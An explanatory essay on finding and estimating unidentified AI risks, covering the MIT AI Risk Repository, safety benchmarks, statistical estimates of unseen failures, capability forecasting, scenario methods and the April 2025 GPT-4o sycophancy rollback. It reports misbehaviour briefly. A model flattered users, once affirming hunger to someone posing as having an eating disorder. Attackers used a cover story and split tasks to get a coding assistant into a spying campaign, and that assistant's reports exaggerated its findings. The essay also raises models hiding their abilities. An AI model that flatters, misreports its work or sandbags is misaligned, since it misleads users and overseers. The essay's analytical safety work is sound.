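The AI Risk Repository is a public database maintained by a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) explain in *The AI Risk Repository* that they compiled it from existing documents rather than thinking up risks themselves. They searched for documents that classify AI risks, copied each risk into a spreadsheet with a quotation and page number, and then sorted the entries.

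The search began in April 2024 and returned more than 17,000 records, according to CSAIL, MIT's computer science and AI laboratory. Two researchers screened them with software that learns from each decision and moves the records most likely to be relevant to the top of the list. One of their conditions for stopping was that 50 records in a row had proved irrelevant. As a check, they had picked four key papers in advance, all of which the software should have brought up. It brought up only three, because a bug had left the fourth several thousand places down the list. When the researchers switched to a different model, that paper appeared within the first two records.

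The check worked because the researchers already knew about the four papers. A paper that nobody had chosen as a test could have been just as hard to find, and they would have needed another way to find it. They also followed citations in both directions and asked experts what was missing, and ended up with 43 documents and 777 risks.

The database leaves out documents that are not in English and documents about a single sector, category of risk or AI tool. A danger described in a paper about hospitals, or in a paper written in Chinese, is therefore included only if a broader English document also describes it.

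Slattery and colleagues then sorted the entries in two ways. Their causal taxonomy records whether a person or an AI system causes the harm, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it arises before or after the system is released. Their domain taxonomy groups entries by subject into seven domains, such as misinformation, and had 23 subdomains at launch. They built each taxonomy by applying an existing scheme to the entries and changing its categories until every relevant risk fit.

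The database lists each risk as the original document presented it, so the total counts entries rather than distinct risks. If 20 documents warn that AI systems may leak personal data, the database has at least 20 entries for that risk.

### What a typical list covers

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) gives the history of the database, with rounded figures for the new entries:

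| Version | Documents added | Total documents | Entries added |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 43 | 43 | about 770 |
| December 2024 | 13 | 56 | about 300 |
| April 2025 | 9 | 65 | about 600 |
| December 2025 | 9 | 74 | about 200 |

Slattery and colleagues put the total at 1,725 in the March 2026 edition of their paper, which is somewhat less than the sum of the rounded additions.

At launch, the average document mentioned 34 per cent of the subdomains. The narrowest covered two and the broadest 16, and MIT CSAIL reported that nearly a quarter of the documents covered less than a fifth of the subdomains. In the 2026 edition, the average is 8 subdomains out of 24, ranging from 1 to 20. Average coverage has stayed at about a third even though the number of documents has grown by more than 70 per cent.

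Some of these omissions are deliberate. One of the documents added in December 2025 analyses six catastrophic risks, so offensive language is outside its scope. But a company that used an average document as its checklist would miss two thirds of the subjects that other people have already written about. The repository makes these known but unlisted risks easy to find, but it can't reveal unanticipated risks, because every entry comes from a document in which someone had already described the risk.

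The scheme has gained one subdomain since launch, multi-agent risks, which appeared as the 24th in the April 2025 version. In December 2024, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Updates* (2024) had still listed changing the categories as a "stretch goal" for the following year. The Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* describes multi-agent risks as those that come from interactions between AI agents. The agents' incentives may lead them into conflict or collusion, or their connections may let one failure set off others. Only 7 per cent of the documents in the 2026 edition mention multi-agent risks.

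The idea predates 2025. Koessler and Schuett reproduce a table that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2022, which sorts scenarios for an AI catastrophe by their technical source and by the path they take. One of its two paths is the interaction of multiple systems. The repository had no category for this risk when it launched two years later, although some entries about it may have appeared under other headings.

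The same table shows how a catalogue can help people find risks that no one has described. Two of its cells contain only a question mark because the researchers knew of no published scenario for those combinations, and a reader can try to work out what would belong there. Koessler and Schuett do something similar with a general classification of global catastrophes, which sorts them by the system affected, how the damage spreads and why prevention fails. Its only AI example was weaponization, but by combining the headings differently they arrive at a scenario in which the food supply comes to rely entirely on AI and breaks down because people trust it too much.

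This works only for risks that the headings can express. The categories in such schemes are typically meant to be exhaustive, but Koessler and Schuett warn that this is rarely possible in practice and that a scheme "will most likely miss some risks or risk sources". They advise AI companies to keep at least two complementary classifications of catastrophic risks and to review them regularly, for example every three or six months. The MIT researchers adjusted their scheme until it had a place for every risk they had collected. That can easily make the scheme look finished, but the fit is no evidence about risks they had not collected. Their updates came after four, four and eight months, and in August 2026 the MIT AI Risk Initiative still listed the December 2025 version as the latest.

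### What safety benchmarks test

Developers often turn recognised risks into benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks or prompts with a scoring rule for comparing models. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks and sorts them by whether people are aware of the risk being tested and whether they understand it, meaning they have empirical knowledge of it or confirmed cases.

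| Category | Benchmarks | Typical content |
|---|---|---|
| Known knowns | 170 | Fixed prompts for a recognised problem, such as bias |
| Known unknowns | 33 | Automated searches for new forms of a recognised problem |
| Unknown knowns | 5 | Problems that machine learning researchers have documented but safety testers mostly ignore |
| Unknown unknowns | 2 | Methods that turned up behaviour nobody had predicted |

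"Unknown knowns" is another name for risks that are known but unlisted. A standard example is distribution shift, in which a model does worse on data unlike its training data. Machine learning researchers have studied this for years, but Yu and colleagues find that safety tests rarely include it. That gap should be fairly easy to close, since the research already exists.

For one of the two benchmarks in the last row, researchers had a language model write the test questions. The other tests how several models interact in a shared environment. Yu and colleagues credit such methods with uncovering herd behaviour among models and problems that worsen as models get larger.

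Yu and colleagues describe their exact counts as indicative, since people did the sorting by hand. The figure of two also understates how often testers search for surprises, because the study covers only benchmarks and open-ended red teaming seldom produces one. When red teaming does find something and someone writes a standard test for it, that test counts as a known known.

More worryingly, only 72 of the 210 benchmarks clearly specify which risks they cover, and 186 rely on fixed data. A developer can therefore report a high score without knowing what the test left out, and readers may take the score as evidence of general safety.

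### Estimating what nobody has found

Some reviewers of the Reactor Safety Study used the operating record of American reactors to judge how much the study had left out. Statisticians have more exact methods for this. All of these methods use how often people have encountered known items to estimate how many they have yet to encounter.

Capture-recapture is the oldest of the three methods described here for counting hidden populations. A biologist nets some fish in a lake, marks them, puts them back and nets a second batch. If a tenth of the second batch have marks, the first batch was probably about a tenth of the fish in the lake.

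Software testers can treat faults as fish. Suppose that two teams test the same program without talking to each other. One finds 30 faults, the other finds 20, and 12 faults are on both lists. The second team has found 12 of the first team's 30, or 40 per cent. If it finds 40 per cent of faults in general, its 20 faults are 40 per cent of the total:

30 × 20 / 12 = 50

Together the teams have found 38 different faults (30 + 20 − 12), so about 12 remain unfound.

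The Good-Turing estimate needs only one list. The British statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953, developing an idea of Alan Turing's from their wartime codebreaking. Suppose that an analyst has collected 200 AI incidents and sorted them by type, and that 12 of the types have occurred only once. The chance that the next incident will be of a new type is about

12 / 200 = 6 per cent

The reason is that any one of the 200 incidents, had it come last, would have been a surprise if no other incident on the list was of its type. That is true of exactly 12 of them. The estimate is rough with so little data. If six other types have occurred exactly twice, the true chance could plausibly be from about 1 to 11 per cent.

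The MIT repository's figures allow a rough trial of the method, with documents in place of incidents. The 43 documents in the repository at launch mentioned a little under eight subdomains each, for a total of about 330 mentions. Only one subdomain, AI welfare and rights, seems to have appeared in a single document. The estimated chance that the next mention would be of a new subdomain was therefore 1 in 330. At that rate, the next 22 documents would contain about 170 mentions and add about half a new subdomain. The repository gained one, which is reasonably close for such a crude calculation, but one subdomain is too few to test the method. The estimate also concerns what people will write about, which may differ from what AI systems will do.

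The Taiwanese statistician Anne Chao proposed an estimate in 1984 for the number of types that nobody has seen. It is now called Chao1, and it compares the types seen once with the types seen twice. If collectors keep meeting the same types again, they are probably running out of new ones. If they have seen many types only once, they have probably missed others by bad luck. With 12 types seen once and six seen twice, the formula gives

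12² / (2 × 6) = 12

so at least about 12 types are still unseen.

The formula comes from a simple case in which there are N equally common types and each turns up λ times on average in the sample. The expected number of types seen exactly once is Nλe^(−λ), and the expected number seen exactly twice is Nλ²e^(−λ)/2. Squaring the first and dividing by twice the second gives Ne^(−λ), which is the expected number not seen at all. When some types are rarer than others, the true number unseen is larger than the formula gives, so Chao1 is a minimum estimate.

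The minimum can be far too low. If there were a thousand more types of incident, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being the next to occur, the odds would be better than four to one that none of them appeared among 200 incidents. The estimate would then stay at 12.

### Uses in software testing and on language models

Stephen Eick and colleagues at AT&T's Bell Laboratories applied capture-recapture to software design reviews in *Estimating Software Fault Content Before Coding* (1992). Several engineers read the same design document separately, and the overlap between their lists of faults gave an estimate of how many they had all missed. Lionel Briand and colleagues compared many versions of the method in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (2000). They found that no version was accurate enough with too few inspectors, and that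 the estimates could be much too low.

The Good-Turing estimate suits fuzzing, in which a program feeds software many generated inputs to make it fail. In *STADS* (2018), the computer scientist Marcel Böhme treated each new behaviour of the software as a new species, so the estimate gives the chance that one more input will reveal a new behaviour. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021), he and two colleagues found that the usual estimates put the remaining risk substantially too low for many modern fuzzers. These fuzzers use what they have just discovered to choose their next inputs, but the estimates assume that the method of sampling stays the same. People who test AI models also follow up whatever has just worked, so the same problem probably affects estimates based on red teaming.

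Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala applied Good-Turing to language models in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024). They proved that a model whose probabilities match its training data must invent facts that follow no pattern, such as what a particular person ate on a particular day. It does so at a rate close to the share of such facts that appear in the data exactly once. The result helps explain hallucination, which was already a known failure, but it doesn't estimate how many other failures exist.

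The developer Anthropic has worked on a different problem: a test uses far fewer prompts than a model receives in later use. If a model behaves well on 1,000 test prompts, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000. Suppose one prompt in a million triggers some dangerous behaviour. A test of 1,000 prompts will almost certainly miss it, but it will occur about ten times a day in a service that receives ten million prompts daily.

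In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones, Meg Tong and colleagues at Anthropic estimate the probability that a model will respond to each test prompt with a particular behaviour, such as helping with dangerous chemistry or seeking power. This probability may be tiny for every prompt tested, but the highest values rise in a regular pattern as the number of prompts grows. The researchers extended this pattern to forecast results for up to a thousand times as many prompts as they had used.

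This is probably the most practical of the methods for a developer about to release a model. It estimates how often a behaviour will occur, but someone has to identify the behaviour first, and the test prompts have to resemble those that users will send.

### Why the estimates can mislead for AI

Capture-recapture, Good-Turing and Chao1 all assume that the population being counted stays the same during the count. Few fish usually enter a lake during a count, but AI developers release new models every few months, and people connect them to new tools. Of the nine documents that the MIT AI Risk Initiative added in December 2025, one is about robots and other AI systems with bodies, and another is about AI agents that run scientific experiments. An estimate based on chatbot incidents does not cover failures that require a robot arm.

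The estimates also come out too low when some failures are harder to find than others. Suppose that a model has 100 faults, half of them easy to find and half hard, and that two teams search for them separately. Each team has a 60 per cent chance of finding any given easy fault and a 10 per cent chance of finding any given hard one. On average each team will find 35 faults, of which 18 or 19 will be on both lists, and capture-recapture will give an estimated total of about 66. The lists overlap so much because both teams find many of the easy faults, and this overlap makes the search look more thorough than it was. Some of the hard faults may appear only after weeks of continuous use, and if neither team tests for that long, those faults cannot affect the estimate.

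Two teams at AI companies are also unlikely to be independent. They read the same papers, use similar tools and have often worked together before, which again increases the overlap between their findings and lowers the estimate. If the teams divide the work between them, however, they will find few of the same faults and the estimate will be too high.

Incident databases add a further bias. The best known, the AI Incident Database, holds over 3,000 cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm, by Slattery and colleagues' count. It relies largely on press reports, so it mostly contains cases that journalists heard about and thought worth reporting. Journalists are more likely to hear about a chatbot that insults a customer than about software that wrongly rejects one job applicant in 50, because each applicant sees only one rejection and has no reason to suspect the software. Companies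 also have little incentive to publicise failures that they catch internally.

Heavily reported types of failure therefore appear repeatedly while others never appear, and this repetition makes a Good-Turing estimate suggest that few types remain. The problem gets worse if an analyst counts news reports instead of incidents, because one notorious event is then counted dozens of times.

The bias can spread to catalogues too. Two of the documents that the MIT group added in December 2025 have categories based on publicly reported incidents, one on 499 cases involving generative AI and the other on 135 involving chatbots. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which also runs an incident tracker, asks AI assistants that use its data to distinguish reported incidents from predicted risks. Predictions are also biased, towards whatever researchers find interesting. Both kinds of list are still useful, because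 researchers may have written about a risk that reporters overlook.

Tests have a similar problem, because testers choose the prompts. Yu and colleagues illustrate this with Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, which failed to refuse 2.2 per cent of test prompts about self-harm and 4.9 per cent of those about hate and toxicity. On these figures, failures on hate and toxicity look about twice as common. When they multiply each rate by how often its subject comes up in a large collection of real conversations, they get about 1 case per 100,000 queries for self-harm and 7 for hate and toxicity. A Good-Turing estimate based on the test prompts would apply to the testers' mix of subjects, not the users'.

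An estimate of unseen types also depends on what counts as a type. Biologists mostly agree on how to separate species, but nobody has settled how to separate types of AI failure. In the trial with the repository, the estimated chance that the next mention would be of a new type was 1 in 330, because the types were 23 broad subdomains. If each differently worded entry counted as its own type, nearly every type would have occurred once, and the same formula would make the next one almost certain to be new. Even a narrow label can cover several things. Yu and colleagues cite research in which prompts labelled "violent wrongdoing" fell into distinct groups, including practical planning and fictional role-play. The estimate means little unless the analyst fixes the categories beforehand and says how broad they are.

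None of these methods accounts for how severe a failure is. A 6 per cent chance of a new type of incident is tolerable if the new types are odd spelling mistakes, but not if one of them is a cyberattack. The available data provide little information about severity. The MIT repository does not record how likely or how severe its risks are. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish between levels of severity, and Yu and colleagues found a principled basis for the levels in just 14 of those.

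Most of these errors make the estimates too low, so the estimates still have some value as minimums. If two test teams search the same areas and find hardly any of the same faults, the developer has learned that many faults remain. If their lists overlap almost completely, the developer has learned much less. Yu and colleagues similarly recommend treating a failure rate measured on a benchmark as the lowest plausible rate in actual use and adding a safety margin, as structural engineers do.

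### A simple model of the backlog

New AI models bring new failures, so the number of undiscovered failures at any moment depends on how quickly new ones appear and how quickly people find them. A simple model with invented figures illustrates this relationship.

Suppose that 12 new failure modes enter a company's systems each year, and that people take six months on average to find each one. Once the process has settled down, the number unfound at any time is the rate of arrival multiplied by the average time to discovery:

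12 per year × 0.5 years = 6

If the company releases models twice as fast, or gives them twice as many new abilities, so that 24 failure modes arrive each year, the backlog of unidentified failures doubles to 12. To bring it back to six, people would have to find each failure in three months. A company can therefore get better at identifying risks every year and still have more unidentified ones than before.

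The time it takes to find a failure can vary widely around the average. Suppose that 11 of the 12 failures each year take one month to find and the last takes 61 months. The average is still six months and the backlog is still six, but about five of those six are now failures that take 61 months to find. So the failures that testers usually find may be a poor guide to those still in the systems.

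The model can also be used to compare spending on discovery with spending on general protection. Suppose each failure does £10,000 of damage for every month it goes unfound, and people repair it as soon as they find it. With six unfound at any time, the damage comes to £720,000 a year. Finding failures in half the time would save £360,000 a year. So would a measure that halves the damage from every unfound failure, such as a limit on what the company's systems can do without a person's approval. Doing both would reduce the damage to £180,000 a year.

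## Forecasting capabilities that no AI system has yet shown

New abilities often bring new failures, so a developer that could predict its next model's abilities could prepare before the model existed. Developers can forecast a future model's average error in predicting text very accurately. They are much worse at forecasting its particular skills, and researchers have disagreed since 2022 about how much of this unpredictability comes from the models and how much from the tests used to measure those skills.

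### Smooth averages and sudden skills

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large collection of text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts. As developers add computation, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), the loss falls along a smooth curve called a scaling law.

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) pointed out that companies have an incentive to build larger models because they can estimate how much general improvement their money will buy, though they can't predict which specific skills will come with it. The paper's plainest example was three-digit addition by GPT-3, a family of models that OpenAI released in 2020. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1 per cent of the sums right, while the version with 13 billion got 8 per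 cent and the one with 175 billion got 80 per cent.

They compared this with the weather, where a season's average is easier to predict than any one day. A smooth average can also hide sudden changes. Suppose a test covers 100 skills, and each time a developer doubles the size of its model, the model fully acquires ten more of them. The average score rises by ten points per doubling, so it is easy to predict. But nobody could tell from this trend which ten skills come next, and one of them might be writing malware that works.

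Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. (Emergent misalignment is a different phenomenon.) They collected dozens of examples in which scores stayed near chance until models reached a certain size, then rose well above chance.

GPT-3's developers misjudged what a larger model could do on the Word in Context test, in which a model has to judge whether a word means the same thing in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance, and they suspected the cause was its design, which processes text only from left to right. They proposed training a model of similar size that reads in both directions. Google later scored above chance with PaLM, which kept the left-to-right design but used about eight times as much training computation.

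### How a scoring rule can produce a jump

Suppose a task takes ten steps and one mistake ruins it. If the steps succeed or fail independently, the chance of completing the task is the chance of success at a single step raised to the tenth power.

| Success at each step | Average steps right out of 10 | Whole task succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

From the top row to the bottom, success at each step rises by about a quarter, while success at the whole task rises more than eightfold. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo used this reasoning to argue that many reported jumps in ability came from the scoring method. When they scored GPT-3's arithmetic answers by the number of wrong digits, rather than as simply right or wrong, performance improved smoothly with model size.

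They also found that small tests make weak models look incapable. A model that gets one sum in 1,000 right will score zero on a 100-question test about nine times out of ten. With more questions, even the smallest GPT-3 models they tested scored above chance.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92 per cent of the emergent abilities that researchers had claimed on it appeared under two scoring rules. One gives credit only if the answer matches the target exactly. The other gives credit only if the model assigns the correct option in a multiple-choice question a higher probability than any other. The paper also shows that the choice of scoring rule can be used to create an apparent jump. Some small image networks got steadily better at reconstructing pictures, but they seemed to acquire the ability suddenly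 when the score counted only pictures reconstructed within a chosen margin of error.

Wei and colleagues had already noticed that all-or-nothing marking could hide gradual gains. They thought this was at best part of the explanation, because jumps also occurred on multiple-choice tests, which don't require a long answer. But multiple-choice marking has a threshold too. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 30 per cent and a wrong one 35 per cent scores nothing, but it gets full marks if a few points shift from the wrong answer to the right one. When Schaeffer and colleagues scored Google's LaMDA models on the probabilities themselves, the jumps they had picked out disappeared.

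Other researchers have found jumps in performance that remain under continuous scoring. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that performance on two large sets of exam questions started to improve only after the model's loss fell below a certain level. This held for all three scoring methods used, two of them continuous. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) describes abrupt changes that appeared simultaneously in several continuous measures. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all, and that nobody yet knows which ones reflect a real change inside the model. Schaeffer and colleagues had not ruled out real emergence.

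The dispute over how to score abilities matters less than it seems when the concern is dangerous abilities. An attack that requires ten steps fails if any one of them fails, so the all-or-nothing score is often the more relevant one. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) similarly argues that the choice of score depends partly on what counts as mastering the task. Scoring each step is still useful as a warning, because testers can see the success rate per step rise from 80 to 90 per cent before an attack becomes reliable.

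A small error in forecasting a model's success rate per step becomes a large error in forecasting whether it will finish a long task. If testers expect 90 per cent success at each step and the next model achieves 95, it will complete a ten-step task 60 per cent of the time instead of 35. Over 100 steps, a success rate of 90 per cent per step gives about 1 chance in 38,000 of finishing, while 99 per cent gives more than 1 in 3. These figures are for a model that never gets a second try. An agent that notices and corrects its mistakes will do better.

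### Predicting test scores from scale

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to see how often performance followed a simple trend as loss fell. It did so on only 18 tasks (39 per cent). On the others, performance worsened with scale, improved and then declined, jumped suddenly, or showed too much noise or too little trend to extrapolate with confidence.

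The results also depended on the details of the experiment. Lourie and colleagues found that changing the sample of text used to measure loss could reverse which of two training datasets looked better. They also compared ten tasks that appeared in two separate studies, and three followed visibly different trends in the two studies. CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, rose and fell in one study and followed a clean curve in the other. Some of the apparent unpredictability may come from limited data. Another test seemed to have no trend in one study because the models were too similar, and the trend was clearer in the study with a wider range of models. Lourie and colleagues allow that better methods may overcome these problems.

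For *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), researchers trained a neural network on the past scores of publicly available models. Its forecasts for 66 tasks had an average error of 1.99 per cent, compared with 3.56 per cent for a standard type of curve. The network also worked on tasks and model families it had not encountered. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) bases its forecasts partly on how much text a model receives along with its question. Its tests used versions of Llama-2 models that can take in longer texts.

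*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes the record of such forecasts as mixed, but finds that models with the same perplexity, a measure calculated from loss, tend to have the same capabilities, even when those capabilities are hard to predict. If that holds, most surprises come from the first model to reach a given perplexity, and testers who examine that model thoroughly learn a good deal about later models that match it.

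But all these methods extrapolate from past scores on existing tests. If nobody has thought of a skill, there are no past scores to use. The Good-Turing estimate can suggest how often something new will turn up, but not what it will be.

### Forecasts that came in too low

Forecasters have also struggled with tests that already exist. When LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems, was published in June 2025, none of the models tested solved any of the hard problems on the first attempt. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel of AI experts how well models would do on these hard problems. The panel forecast 14 per cent, and models reached 33 per cent.

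The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, measures progress in cybersecurity by the length of task a model can complete, counted in the time a human expert would need. It estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, then revised the figure to 4.7 months, and newer models exceeded the faster trend too. The revision makes a large difference to anyone planning defences, because over two years, doubling every 8 months multiplies the length by 8, while doubling every 4.7 months multiplies it by about 34.

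Although those two forecasts were too low, forecasters can also expect too much. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. A decade later, hospitals were still recruiting radiologists. His advice did not distinguish how well AI can read a scan from what hospitals will do once it can.

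### Capability, detection and harm

To forecast whether an AI system will cause harm, one has to predict whether it will have a dangerous capability, whether testers will notice it, and what people or AI agents will do with it. Predicting one of these well may help little with predicting the others.

A skill can go undetected until someone gives the model an input that brings it out. Ganguli and colleagues warned that developers may be unaware of most of a model's capabilities even after training it. The makers of the fantasy game AI Dungeon adapted GPT-3 for role-play, but players found prompts that got the model to discuss any topic.

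Tests can greatly underestimate what a model can do. In 2022 Takeshi Kojima and colleagues added the words "Let's think step by step" to the prompts for one of OpenAI's models. Its score on a set of arithmetic word problems rose from about 18 to 79 per cent without further training. A tester who had examined the same model a month earlier could have honestly reported that it was bad at such problems. *Dark Speculation* adds that a model might deliberately conceal its abilities, and that even open-ended testing may fail to reveal them.

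Harm depends on much more than an AI system's capabilities. Someone has to want to cause it, get access to the system and overcome any other obstacles, and potential victims can take precautions. *Dark Speculation* describes an exercise by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in which teams playing terrorists planned biological attacks. Access to a language model made little difference to their plans, but the exercise could not show whether the same teams would later find better ways to use it. Similarly, even a perfect forecast of how well AI will find software flaws would not show whether owners will use that ability to repair their systems before intruders use it to break in.

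*Dark Speculation* opens with the science fiction writer Frederik Pohl's remark that a good story should predict "not the automobile but the traffic jam". An engineer in 1900 could have forecast the top speed of cars for decades ahead without learning anything about traffic jams, which depend on how many people buy cars and when and where they drive them.

### Scenario analysis and pre-mortems

Planners can use scenario analysis to try to imagine dangers that they cannot predict by extrapolation. A group first chooses a question and a period, such as how AI might affect a hospital's computers over the next three years. It then lists the forces that could change the answer and picks those that are both important and uncertain. For the hospital, these might be whether AI agents can break into networks without human help and whether hospitals can obtain equally good AI for defence.

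The two forces combine into four possible futures. The group describes each one, decides how it would respond, and chooses early signs of which one is developing. Some actions, such as keeping copies of patient records offline, help in all four, so the hospital can take them without knowing which to expect. In the method's best-known success, planners at the oil company Shell described a sharp rise in oil prices before the crisis of 1973.

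The psychologist Gary Klein popularised a quicker method, the pre-mortem, in 2007. Before a project starts, the leader asks the team to imagine that the project has failed completely. Each member spends a few minutes alone writing down reasons for the failure. They take turns reading the reasons out until the list is complete and then look for ways to strengthen the plan.

A pre-mortem asks everyone for reasons a project might fail, so people with doubts can raise them without seeming disloyal. This makes it well suited to known but unlisted risks, which someone in the room may already suspect. A pre-mortem in 1978 for reactors like the one at Three Mile Island might have brought out the warnings about a stuck valve, if it had included the engineers who wrote them. Pre-mortems are less likely to uncover a danger that nobody in the room suspects.

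### The "Dark Speculation" proposal

In *Dark Speculation*, Daniel Carpenter and three Harvard colleagues propose making scenario writing a permanent process linked to insurance. They start from an exercise the US government already runs for terrorism insurance. Officials give insurers a detailed story in which a car bomb containing radioactive caesium explodes at a named street corner in Atlanta, at 11 a.m. on a particular Tuesday, with the wind from the south-west. The insurers then estimate the property damage, lost business and claims for injured workers. Nothing like this has happened in Atlanta, but the location and wind direction let an insurer work out which of its customers would be downwind.

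For AI, the process would have six steps:

1. An agency, which could be a public body, a non-profit organisation or an insurer, writes one detailed story of a catastrophe.
2. Underwriters, who assess risks for insurers, estimate how likely the events are and how much they would cost.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters watch for real incidents and update their estimates of those.
4. The agency combines the figures into an estimate of all the risk that people have either observed or imagined so far.
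5. It publishes the story and the new estimate.
6. It writes another story, and the process repeats.

A small calculation shows what the process could add. Suppose that an event in one story has a 1 in 200 chance of happening each year and would cost £2 billion, so it adds £10 million a year to the expected loss. An analyst who studies only past events has, say, a 30 per cent chance of thinking of it unprompted. On average, that analyst's estimate will be too low by

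(1 − 0.3) × 0.005 × £2 billion = £7 million a year.

Carpenter and colleagues want one group of people to write the stories and another, the underwriters, to estimate the odds. A vivid account can make a catastrophe seem more likely than it is, and underwriters who did not write it are freer to call it far-fetched.

Under their definition, mitigation requires that someone has already imagined a catastrophe, including a point at which a different action would have reduced the loss. In one example, a terrorist uses an AI system to design a nerve agent and spreads it on the New York subway. The authorities could arrange for such a request to trigger an alert, then inspect laboratories and warn passengers. This fits the design reading of the claim about unidentified risks, because each measure addresses a step in the scenario. But some of the measures, like a quick way to warn subway passengers,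 would also help in other emergencies, such as a fire.

The main objection is that imagined scenarios reflect the assumptions of the people who write them. Refrigeration engineers in 1930 could have written a hundred scenarios without mentioning damage to the ozone layer. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that writers may favour events that resemble familiar ones, are unusually dramatic, or fall within their own expertise. They recommend varied teams and audits of how the scenarios are developed, and maintain that even biased speculation is better than none if it keeps producing new scenarios.

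That defence is reasonable for finding risks but weaker for measuring them. Their mathematics allows for errors in the estimated losses but assumes that these average out to zero. Underwriters who share the same assumptions may all be wrong in the same direction, and if the event has never happened, they have no real losses to check their estimates against. *Dark Speculation* mentions in a footnote that a growing collection of stories could also make analysts too confident that little remains to be imagined. If the stories are published, attackers could learn from them, and a misaligned AI system could choose harmful actions that the stories leave out. Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some scenarios private, though this would make them harder to share and check.

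### The 2018 report on malicious use

In February 2018, Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and 24 other researchers published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which covered technology that already existed or seemed plausible within five years. They expected AI to make attacks cheaper by taking over work that had required skilled people. Their examples included personalised phishing messages and software that finds weaknesses in computer systems and adapts as its targets respond.

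Events have confirmed much of this. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding assistant, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. In November it described a spying campaign against about 30 targets, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in at only a few decision points. A few of the attempted break-ins succeeded. The model's reports exaggerated its findings and sometimes included made-up login details. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical evidence for others to check its account.

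A report that describes many dangers will probably get some right, so its misses count too. In one scenario from Brundage and colleagues' report, a cleaning robot carries a bomb into a government ministry and detonates it when it recognises the minister. No such assassination is known to have taken place. The timing was also off, since the spying campaign came more than two years after the report's five-year period had ended. But automated hacking was one of the main predictions, and the report explained why it would appeal to attackers, which is much more specific than a general warning that criminals will use new technology.

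They did not predict how the spies would get a commercial coding assistant to help them. The spies told Claude that it was working for a legitimate security company, and split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Someone would have had to think of that deception first to build a safeguard against it. Anthropic still noticed the suspicious activity because it was already monitoring for misuse, and the monitoring did not depend on having predicted the cover story. It investigated for about ten days, closed the accounts and notified the organisations affected.

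## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 that flattered its users

In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT praise its users and agree with them far too readily, then withdrew it within days. This behaviour is called sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear, whether or not it is accurate. Researchers had been measuring it for years, and OpenAI's staff had discussed it, but none of the company's release tests measured it.

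### From release to rollback

The update changed GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI trained each new version partly by reinforcement learning. In this method, the model writes answers to prompts, several reward signals score the answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers that score highly.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, explains that the update combined changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

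Invented scores show how this could happen. Suppose that, out of 10, an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 with users, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If the main signal carries 80 per cent of the weight, the honest answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6. With equal weights, the flattering answer wins by 7.5 to 6.5, so training rewards flattery even though the honest answer still scores higher on the main signal.

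OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. That day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted that it "improved both intelligence and personality" (Neowin, 2025). Users soon complained. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats a case that *Bloomberg* reported, in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations about hunger. ChatGPT's reply included "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger".

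By Sunday OpenAI's staff had concluded that the model was not behaving as they intended. Late that night they removed much of the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version for everyone, which took about 24 hours.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI blamed the flattery on too much attention to short-term feedback. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, found that explanation "relatively thin" but welcomed the longer one of 2 May, which he compared to a good report on a service outage.

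### Why the checks did not stop the release

The account of 2 May describes four kinds of check.

| Check | What it looked at | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly direct harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Did not block the release |
| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model felt to use | Some testers felt it was slightly off |
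| Comparison on live users (A/B test) | Ratings, side-by-side preferences, usage | Users seemed to like it |

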